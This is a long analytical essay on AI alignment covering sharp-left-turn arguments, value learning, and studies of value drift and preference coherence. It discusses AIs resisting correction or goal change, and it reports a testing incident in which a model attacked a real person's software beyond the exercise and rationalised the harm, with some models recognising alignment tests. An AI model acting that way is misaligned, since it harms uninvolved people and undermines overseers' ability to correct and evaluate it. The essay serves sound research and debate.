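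1. At some point an AI will become able to master fields far from anything in its training, such as physics and bioengineering.
2. Ability spreads this widely because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and because reality corrects mistakes.
3. Nothing comparable corrects a goal. An agent can reason well in the service of almost any goal, and feedback cannot separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training.
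4. Greater competence also gives the agent reasons to get around the constraints its trainers added. For example, it can work out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goal.
5. So when its ability leaps ahead, the good behaviour that training produced will not keep up.

The Goodfire essay illustrates the contrast between the second and third premises. Suppose a model has learned from flawed training data that the answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with the digit 2. When it relies on this to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can find the error. A model that has learned to make people dependent on it gets no such signal unless its trainers provide one, which they can do only while they supervise the model and notice the problem. The third premise is therefore true of correction without people. An argument for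 the conclusion also has to show that people will be too slow or will not know what to do.

Soares draws an analogy with human evolution. Our ancestors could not reason about genes, so natural selection favoured hunger, a liking for sex and other drives that helped them pass their genes on. Their descendants learned to reason about genes but still did not care about spreading them, and they invented contraception. Humans became capable enough to land on the moon without adopting what Soares treats as evolution's goal.

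*Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of the post, suggests how ordinary training could produce the same result. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together serve some goals fairly well. Training rewards better performance, so it pushes the network toward becoming a more coherent agent that pursues goals more effectively. But training does not reward keeping the old goals, which the loose collection stored in a different form, so the new agent may pursue something else. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem and gives no measurements.

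None of this requires an AI to improve itself. Soares points out that humans surpassed other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains. He thinks the turn comes when an intelligence becomes general enough, and that self-improvement is only one way to become that general.

He also considers the good conduct of earlier systems weak evidence against the turn. If a model learns to answer moral questions as well as other questions, he says, that shows little about what a far more capable model will pursue. He concedes that this is inconvenient, because sceptics may not see convincing evidence until it is too late.

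### Whether training resembles evolution

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, traces the leap in human ability to a peculiarity of evolution. Almost everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only small changes in the genes carry over. If a brain updates itself twice a second for twenty years, it goes through about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Culture let people pass on some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if only one part in ten thousand survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

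AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, so he sees no comparable reserve of learning that an AI could suddenly draw on. This is an objection to the first premise, or at least to the expectation that wide-ranging ability will arrive abruptly. A commenter on his post notes that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups, a second leap that the arrival of culture does not explain.

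Pope also disputes the lesson about goals, arguing that each person learns afresh rather than being trained by evolution in one environment and then released into another. Someone who grows up surrounded by modern technology has had different training from someone who grew up in the Stone Age, so it is unsurprising that they want different things. This is a good reason not to read human history as one trained system going astray. It is less reassuring about a series of AI models, since each new model also learns afresh, partly from material that earlier models wrote.

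Pope thinks AI could advance very quickly, either because AIs do AI research or because they gather and refine their own training data. The first route doesn't worry him much. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, such as better ways to balance a model's size against its data, and expects none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. Some techniques would need adjusting, and those that depend on a network's internal structure might not carry over. The second route worries him more, because models take their values mostly from their data, and training later models on the output of earlier ones could have effects that are hard to predict. He still thinks the risk is manageable. However, the advances on his list were fairly modest, and a seed AI might make much larger changes to its own design.

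Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy but thinks a better one leads to a similar worry. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. They generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build further ideas on those. Byrnes thinks Pope's account covers the first step and neglects the other two. An AI that could do all three by itself would keep discovering new options and new ways of thinking, which would keep leading it into situations unlike its training.

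To replace the analogy, Byrnes invents a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to reproduce. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sweet food and an urge to explore, tests them in Stone Age Africa, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People still have exactly the drives she installed, but they have changed their environment. Pope's main objection doesn't apply to this story because it doesn't rely on evolution or a billion-fold waste of learning. However, the story depends on Ev staying away for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can watch their systems and intervene. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that close supervision will last once AIs can run the whole process alone.

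He judged in early 2025 that no public model could do so to any significant degree. Anthropic's 2026 tests of research skill suggest that models have since improved more at generating ideas than at selecting them. He expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

### Whether values generalise further than ability

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge disputes the third premise. He thinks judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's sense of what is good should generalize further than its abilities. The part of a training system that scores a model's answers is often a small addition to a much larger network, and it works reasonably well without much effort. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations,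 long before they can get it. People also discuss values constantly, so a language model has plenty of material to learn them from.

This argument is persuasive for many unfamiliar outcomes. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could presumably extend them in the same way to things nobody can do yet. But the comparison with proofs has limits. Checking a proof is easy because the rules of proof are fixed, whereas in the coma case the standard itself is in doubt. The argument is also mainly about whether an AI can tell what people would approve of. The next section discusses whether it would act on that knowledge.

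As a safeguard, Millidge also proposes that an AI should assume an outcome is bad when it is unsure about it. This would remove much of the danger of untested options, but also rule out some useful new treatments. The safeguard works only if the AI is unsure when it should be. If it still judges patients by their readings, it will not be unsure about a coma with perfect readings. Millidge warns that a capable model trained to maximize its rating from a much weaker judge may find outcomes that the judge overrates. This problem gets worse as the gap in ability between the two widens, however long the gap took to open. A fast gain makes it even worse if developers improve the AI but not the judge.

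### Experiments on how far values carry

Several recent experiments have tested a modest version of the dispute, whether values that a model learns in one setting carry over to others, with mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studied extra training, between a model's long first stage and its final adjustments, on documents intended to make the model either more or less aligned. The two kinds of document led to different scores on tests that resembled them, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the scores were much the same. OpenAI calls these early negative results and hopes that other varieties of the method will do better.

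Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more success with a related method in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a Model Spec, a written description of how a developer wants a model to behave, and then trained them to behave well. Two models given identical training in the second stage could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour in models working as agents. These results support both Pope's expectation that ordinary engineering can improve how values generalise and Soares's point that the same feedback is compatible with more than one set of values.

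*Selective Generalization* comes closer to his conclusion, because it studies how a model's values change when developers train it to be more capable. It found a consistent trade-off between gains in ability and alignment, and mixing examples of good behaviour into the training data was not enough to prevent the loss of alignment.

All three studies used models that people trained and supervised throughout. Byrnes argues that observing such models cannot settle what will happen once an AI learns openly and without help, because that transition has not yet happened. Experiments could still narrow the disagreement. Pope proposed picking one alignment technique and one technical advance at random, applying both to the same model, and measuring whether the advance weakens the technique. Researchers could repeat this with progressively larger advances to see whether the damage grows. They could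 then compare one large advance with several small ones that add up to the same ability, to see whether it matters that the gain comes all at once.

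## Whether fast learning helps a system to grasp subtle values and to adopt them

Suppose a dying patient wants to stay in hospital, near the nurses she knows, rather than die at home. The hospital's AI might represent this preference in its model of the patient. It might also predict how she would apply the preference to a case nobody has discussed, such as a move to a hospice where one of those nurses works. And it might act on the preference by letting her stay, even though her death will then count against the hospital's quality score.

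Learning quickly from few examples helps a system to represent and predict what people value, because what a person wants is a fact that can be learned like any other. It is much less clear that fast learning makes the system adopt those values. A good swindler can predict what his victims care about and uses that knowledge to rob them. Millidge's argument that values generalise further than ability was mostly about prediction.

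### Why human values are hard to write down

*Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that human values are not simple. If they were, programmers could write them into a seed AI and it would not have to learn them. The entry starts from the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people might value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom, and claims that nobody could encode the list in a page of Python code. Many items also seem to lack a simple definition that would distinguish the valuable form from a worthless imitation, such as a friend from a machine that flatters. The entry concedes that one can't establish this for certain without first settling what makes anything valuable.

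In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes it very likely that the outcome its user specifies will occur. The user's mother is in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre. An explosion that throws her out would satisfy the request. The device also avoids any future in which the user presses its regret button, but this doesn't rule out a future in which a burning beam kills him before he can reach it.

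Yudkowsky also holds that values are fragile, meaning that a goal capturing most of what people value could still produce a future with almost no value. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) gives a short version of the argument, and *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* gives a longer one. His best-known example is an AI that has every human value except boredom. It might find the best experience and fill the universe with repetitions of it.

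An invented example shows that omitting a value from an AI's goal can do much more damage than giving one too much weight. A hospital has 100 hours of staff time to divide among treatment, pain relief and company, and the true value of a division is the cube root of the three amounts multiplied together. The best division is equal and is worth 33.3. An AI that overrates treatment and divides the hours 40, 30 and 30 achieves 33.0, a loss of about 1 percent. An AI whose goal omits company divides them 50, 50 and 0, which is worth 0. Tětek and colleagues' result that a slightly wrong utility function does limited damage does not cover this case, because the AI gives its highest score to a worthless division. The damage also depends on how much the AI controls. If it could move only ten hours from company to the other two uses, starting from the equal division, the result would still be worth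 32.5.

The AI researcher Katja Grace has objected that examples like boredom involve a rather specific kind of slight error, the deletion of an entire value. A system that learns from a great deal of human behaviour may be more likely to misjudge how much a value matters than to miss something that people care about every day. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that slightly flawed values would be a problem in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard, but proposes building systems that follow instructions safely, which tolerate more error. This seems right for an assistant that does one task at a time. But an AI that builds its successor would also have to pass on its restraint, because a successor without it would not tolerate the same errors.

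### The interval for giving a system its values

If programmers can't write the values down, they have to wait until the system can learn them. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that an early seed AI may be too limited to represent anything as subtle as human well-being, so developers can't make that its goal. By the time it understands the concept, it may be able to stop them from replacing the goal it already has, and an agent of the kind Omohundro described has a motive to do so. The developers therefore have to change the goal after the system understands the concept and before it can stop them.

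Let *A* be the level of ability at which a system understands human values well enough to receive them as a goal, and let *B* be the level at which it could resist the change. If ability doubles every *T* months, the interval lasts

*T* × log₂(*B*/*A*)

If *B* is eight times *A*, the system has to double its ability three times to get from *A* to *B*. That takes three years if ability doubles every year, and three months if it doubles every month. The gain per improvement cycle also matters. A system that gains 10 percent per cycle takes about 22 cycles to get from *A* to *B*, while one that doubles its ability each cycle takes three. A system that improves tenfold in one cycle could jump from below *A* to above *B*, so its developers would never have a version that could understand the new goal but not resist it.

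Learning from few examples has the opposite effect, because it lowers *A*. If a better learner understands people's values at half the general ability, the interval grows by one doubling of ability. In the example, this adds a year at the slow rate but only a month at the fast one. A seed AI that learned efficiently and improved rapidly could therefore give its developers more or less time, depending on which effect was larger.

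The formula greatly simplifies ability by treating it as a single quantity. A system might learn to discuss ethics long before it could copy itself, plan or deceive, or it might become an excellent programmer while knowing almost nothing about people. In the second case *B* could be lower than *A*, and there would be no safe interval, however fast or slowly the system learned.

### Value learning

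Value learning tries to avoid the need to replace a goal. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that starts with many candidate utility functions and assigns each a probability, which it revises as evidence comes in. It then scores an outcome by the average

Σ *P*(*U* | evidence) × *U*(outcome)

where the sum runs over every candidate *U*. The agent's view of what is good can change completely while this formula, which is its goal, stays the same.

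Suppose the hospital's AI thinks a patient is equally likely to care most about a longer life or about comfort. The scores below are invented.

| Care | Score if she values longer life | Score if she values comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive treatment | 1 | 0 |
| Hospice care | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the AI has to choose without asking her, intensive treatment has an expected score of 0.5 and hospice care 0.4. If it asks first and she answers truthfully, its expected score is 0.8 (half of 1 plus half of 0.6), so it has a reason to ask. An AI with the fixed goal of longer life would have no reason to ask, because it would choose intensive treatment whatever she said.

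*The Value Learning Problem*, a report by Soares that MIRI released in January 2015, discusses how to build a system that learns values, in particular from labelled examples. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda compares this to image recognition. Writing a rule that identifies cats in pictures is implausibly hard, but people can build a system that learns to identify them. The agenda adds that designers have to make a system pursue its operators' intentions as well as work them out.

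Learning values also differs from learning facts because an agent already has values while it is learning new ones. These can give it a reason to manipulate the process, as Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection*. The AI in the example could make its task easier by choosing which values to learn. It might ask the patient a leading question that almost everyone answers with "longer life". If it took the answer at face value, it could expect a score of 1, instead of the 0.8 it would get by asking fairly.

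An AI that reasoned correctly about evidence would gain nothing from this, because it would know that the patient would have given the same answer in either case. Its probabilities would stay at one half each and its expected score at 0.5. Armstrong shows that designers can fully solve the problem for agents that use probabilities over utility functions in a suitable way, but he notes that this may be too restrictive for agents in general. The designers must also supply the rule that connects evidence to values. If their rule treats a signed consent form as proof of what a patient wants, an AI that learns well will get better at obtaining signatures.

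### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore thought the usual stories about misread goals were incoherent. In one, an AI that has to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, an AI rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) asks how a system could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that benevolence might involve forcing such things on people.

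His argument has the following steps.

1. An advanced AI knows that its own reasoning is fallible. Its concepts fit the world only loosely, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. When its programmers protest that the dopamine plan is not what they meant, their protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong somewhere.
3. An AI that carries out the plan anyway must be treating its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
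4. A coherent system can't know that it is fallible and also act on that doctrine. It would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

Loosemore expects the redesigned system to work by what he calls swarm relaxation. Many small elements, most with no clear meaning of their own, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The system's motives would work the same way, so no single statement of a goal could cause a disaster. A dopamine drip might satisfy the constraint that people should feel pleasure, but it would violate many others about consent, conversation, work and family. Loosemore points out that the world's roughly seven billion people are already such systems, whereas nobody has built a logic-based AI with general intelligence.

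The forecast about architecture has held up fairly well. Today's most general systems are neural networks, whose knowledge is spread over many elements without clear meanings, and they have no explicit utility function. Having many weak constraints also makes a system less sensitive to a single error. If 200 constraints count equally and one is wrong, it contributes only half a percent of the total. But this protects the system only if the errors are independent. If trainers derive 150 of the constraints from the same patient ratings, a bias in the ratings skews three quarters of them in the same direction. The same stability then makes the bias harder to correct, because fixing a single constraint would change very little.

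### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, had answered the general claim a year earlier in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, which quotes Loosemore's earlier remarks. He agrees that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did. But the makers program only the seed, at a time when neither they nor the seed fully understands human values, and whatever they write determines how the system goes on to change itself.

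Programmers might write an instruction such as "when you are clever enough to understand what we value, adopt those values". Bensinger replies that this instruction also has to exist as code. The seed needs a test for whether it has found the right values, and the programmers have to design that test with the understanding they already have. A mistake in the test would direct all the later system's intelligence toward the wrong target. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence for help, because it doesn't exist until they have finished.

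Bensinger also argues that a seed must be good at making good programmers to start an intelligence explosion, but need not know any moral psychology. Understanding people would not make a system safe, either. Bensinger thinks most humans would unintentionally do harm if they had unlimited power, which weakens Loosemore's appeal to the seven billion.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* applies the same reply to Loosemore's paper. On Yudkowsky's view, the AI would listen to the programmers' protests, believe them, and know that they now regard its goal as a mistake. It would still carry on, because nobody had programmed it to want what they want.

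This reply succeeds against the second step of Loosemore's argument, at least for an AI with a fixed goal. Suppose the AI's goal is a high score for quality of care, and a doctor tells it that the score was meant to measure patients' health. The AI can accept this without finding an error in its reasoning, because it never believed that the score measured health. It only predicted, correctly, that discharging dying patients would raise the score.

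Loosemore's argument works much better for a value learner. An AI that aims at whatever patients value has to estimate what that is, and a protest is evidence that the estimate is wrong. If the AI knows that it is fallible, it should stop and check. His confidence would therefore be justified if designers had already made the goal depend on what people mean, which is the part Bensinger considers hard. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of Loosemore's paper, makes a weaker prediction, that a self-modifying AI would make itself "less unstable, and (probably) safer", where the original said "safe".

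### What language models changed

All of this preceded systems that could hold a conversation about ethics. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4's ability to do so counts against part of MIRI's earlier case. That part concerns value identification, a problem he places between understanding values and caring about them. He does not claim that MIRI thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. Solving value identification requires a function that people can actually consult and that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does. An AI's understanding of values isn't enough, because the AI might lie or stay silent.

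Barnett collects statements suggesting that MIRI expected this to be hard. Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. An Arbital page from the same period reported that every formal proposal for a function that would learn the true values from evidence had quickly failed. GPT-4 usually gives sensible answers to ethical questions and does what people intend, so Barnett thinks people could soon ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer. He says explicitly that this would not make any AI care about the answer.

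One reply from MIRI's side is that the hard part was always getting an AI to care. Soares has said that most of the alignment problem is about "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less about choosing where to point it. Barnett accepts that MIRI always saw getting an AI to care as an extra difficulty, but he argues that at some point it also thought choosing where to point the AI was hard. His quotations are quite persuasive evidence of what MIRI used to think.

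Another reply is that a function as good as an average person's judgement isn't good enough, because a system that searches widely for the highest rating tends to find an outcome the function overrates. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky set a human standard in his essay on wishes, where he complained that a wish leaves out judgements the user's own brain would make. That is a fair point about the essay, but it doesn't make the function safe to maximise. Using the function to veto plans that a system had found in some other way would be much safer, because the system would then not be searching for the function's mistakes.

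MIRI's Bensinger has also conceded that he and his colleague Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched humans at general science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had responded "Well said" to the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". He seems to have expected a short interval between understanding and resistance, with *A* only a little below *B*. Language models reached a good working knowledge of human values while they were still easy to retrain, so the interval has been much longer.

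Soares accepted that one possible reason for worry had not come true. An AI that developed from a mathematically simple seed, with very little exposure to people, might have found humanity completely foreign. Today's models instead start from an enormous amount of human writing. A later system that learned mostly from its own experiments could still move away from that starting point, but it would have begun with the relevant concepts.

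### When models acquire the values they express

Companies usually train a language model to predict text first, which gives it general knowledge, and then shape its behaviour in post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined when during post-training a model's expressed values change. They saved copies of four models at regular intervals, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each copy 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic. On a sample of 100, its judgements matched those of two of the researchers 92 percent of the time.

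Most of the change in values came in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and much of it came early. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, it became hardly more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Each shift matched the leaning of the dataset, as about 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the shift in values was a side effect.

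The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. With two popular datasets, this changed the models' stances relatively little. Bhatia and her colleagues call the effect minimal, which is a little too strong, since support on climate change rose by 20 points with one training algorithm and 27 with another. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which most pairs of answers differed in style but expressed much the same values.

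To test this, they made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. With these pairs, the choice of training algorithm mattered a great deal. When the pairs favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. When the pairs favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way. Values from an earlier stage of training can therefore persist through later training, even though these small models showed no sign of trying to protect them.

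The study measured what models say about contested topics, not what drives their actions. It also left out the first stage of training, when some values may already form. But it supports the view that a model can understand a range of values and then quickly come to express one of them, depending on which examples it sees. For a developer who trains a new model in every improvement cycle, the choice of those examples may matter more than how well the model understands ethics. Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 follow-up by Josh Engels and others that found a similar pattern in the safety properties of Google's Gemini models.

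### Knowing that an action is harmful and doing it anyway

An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared what a model says about an action with what it does. In July 2026, the institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

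During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have mistakenly believed that he or she was not real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by recreating the moment before the attack in a simulation. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

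With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked just as often as before, and it attacked in every sample even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. For some of the six, the gap between answers and actions was less clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

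Mythos 5 could therefore represent its target as a person and predict that people would object, but neither changed its behaviour. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, however, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. That is still worrying, but the contrast suggests that the model responded far more to instructions than to its own knowledge of the harm.

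One possible explanation is that the model didn't think about harm while it was busy with the task. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In other runs, Mythos 5 found reasons to dismiss the problem. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all the ones they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

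They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks, though they acknowledge their evidence for the cause is indirect. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did. The investigation covers only hacking exercises and relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

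A wider test put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60 percent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test.

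These findings also bear on Barnett's proposal to ask a model whether an outcome is good. When asked separately, Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about the attack, so its knowledge could have been used to check its actions. But the further it got into the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Developers who want to use a model's judgement as a safeguard would do better to ask a copy that has not been working on the task.

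## Whether more capable models have steadier values

A system can preserve its values only if they are fairly steady to begin with. Two studies of language models seem to disagree about whether more capable models are steadier. One found that larger models choose between outcomes more consistently, as if from a single ranking. The other found that when models fail at hard tasks, their mistakes are often erratic, and that making the models larger doesn't reliably make the mistakes less so.

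### Preferences that fit a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The researchers showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which state it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of picking the first one would cancel out. This gave them the probability that the model would choose one state over the other.

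They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* fluctuates from one occasion to the next around an average μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that converts a gap into a probability. If two outcomes are one point apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 percent of the time. If they are two points apart, it should do so 98 percent of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the model's choices as closely as possible. If a model has no consistent ranking, no set of values will match well.

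The match improved steadily with scale. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, like the hospital AI's circular preferences among surgery, drugs and waiting. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1 percent. These models also acted on their rankings to some extent when they could answer freely. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option they ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time.

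To study goal preservation, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked differently, described a future in which its preference between them had reversed, and had the model compare this future with other outcomes. The larger the model, the lower it ranked futures in which its strong preferences had reversed, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But the researchers caution that the result doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes. A model might rank these futures low simply because people often write about losing their convictions as a misfortune.

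### Criticisms and replications

A model that has no preference still has to answer "A" or "B". If its answers split evenly, the fitted utilities correctly show indifference. But a faint association with a word in one option may tip the answer the same way every time, and the method then records a preference.

This may explain the study's finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added a neutral option. GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and the ranking of countries disappeared. They also gave five models an opinion survey and found that changing only its format, for example by reversing the order of the answer options, often shifted a model's opinions by more than the typical difference between countries. Their findings cast more doubt on the particular values than on the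 trend toward coherence, because a model that always values lives equally is also coherent.

A more demanding test is whether preferences stay consistent when the options change. If a model prefers a new vaccine to a new bridge, it should also prefer a more effective vaccine to the same bridge. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this with 100 "value ladders", each containing seven versions of one outcome, from least to most attractive. It compares every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passes a comparison if it never becomes less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improves.

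On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5 percent of these comparisons, even though models picked the better of two versions about 97 percent of the time when they saw them side by side. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25 percent, the middle one 54 percent and the largest 41 percent. Letting the smallest model reason before answering raised its score to 58 percent, above the largest model's score without reasoning.

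The test counts even a single small dip as a failure, although most of the curves rose overall. It also passes a model that rejects all seven versions equally often, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the top score of 80 percent, produced notably flat curves. The exact order of the models therefore means little, but the results give no sign that coherence of this kind simply grows with size.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about preferences expressed in amounts of money. If a model values one flat at $30 a month more than a second, and the second at $20 more than a third, it should value the first at $50 more than the third. A model that gives the last difference as $80 fails this test, even though its preferences contain no cycle.

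The best replication of the original trend is *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which used choices with consequences. Twenty models from ten companies chose between two questions or two work assignments, then started on the one they had chosen. On 900 pairs of questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). But some weaker models tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation for cycles was −0.60 on the questions and only −0.25 on the work assignments, which is too weak to distinguish from no trend among 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider choosing by position incoherent too. That is reasonable, but no longer choosing by position is only a modest step toward having steady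 values.

Some of the steadier preferences also seem to have been unintended. More capable models had a stronger preference for creative work over tedious work of the same length, such as sorting words alphabetically. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* on seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of choices not used in the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks, presented as a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know about the promises preferred the entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable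 from chance.

The models could do better, because urging them to make an effort produced the preferred entry 77 percent of the time. They did write somewhat worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. So a model's values can affect its work, but a ranking fitted to paired choices didn't predict how hard the model would try.

### Errors without a pattern

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether a model that fails keeps making the same mistake, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or makes a different mistake each time. They used a standard formula from statistics:

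error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and his colleagues define error-incoherence as the ratio of total variance to total error. It is 0 if all the error comes from bias and 1 if all of it comes from variance.

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 milligrams, and four AIs each recommend a dose many times.

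| Recommended dose (mg) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 104 or 116, equally often | 100 | 36 | 136 | 0.26 |
| 100 or 104, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |

The AI in the bottom row has one seventeenth the error of the one above it, and its doses vary less. Its error-incoherence is nearly twice as high because its bias has fallen by a larger factor than its variance. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall.

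The researchers applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), tasks that involve fixing real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

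The effect of model size was mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about each one. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both groups.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They take this to mean that larger models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

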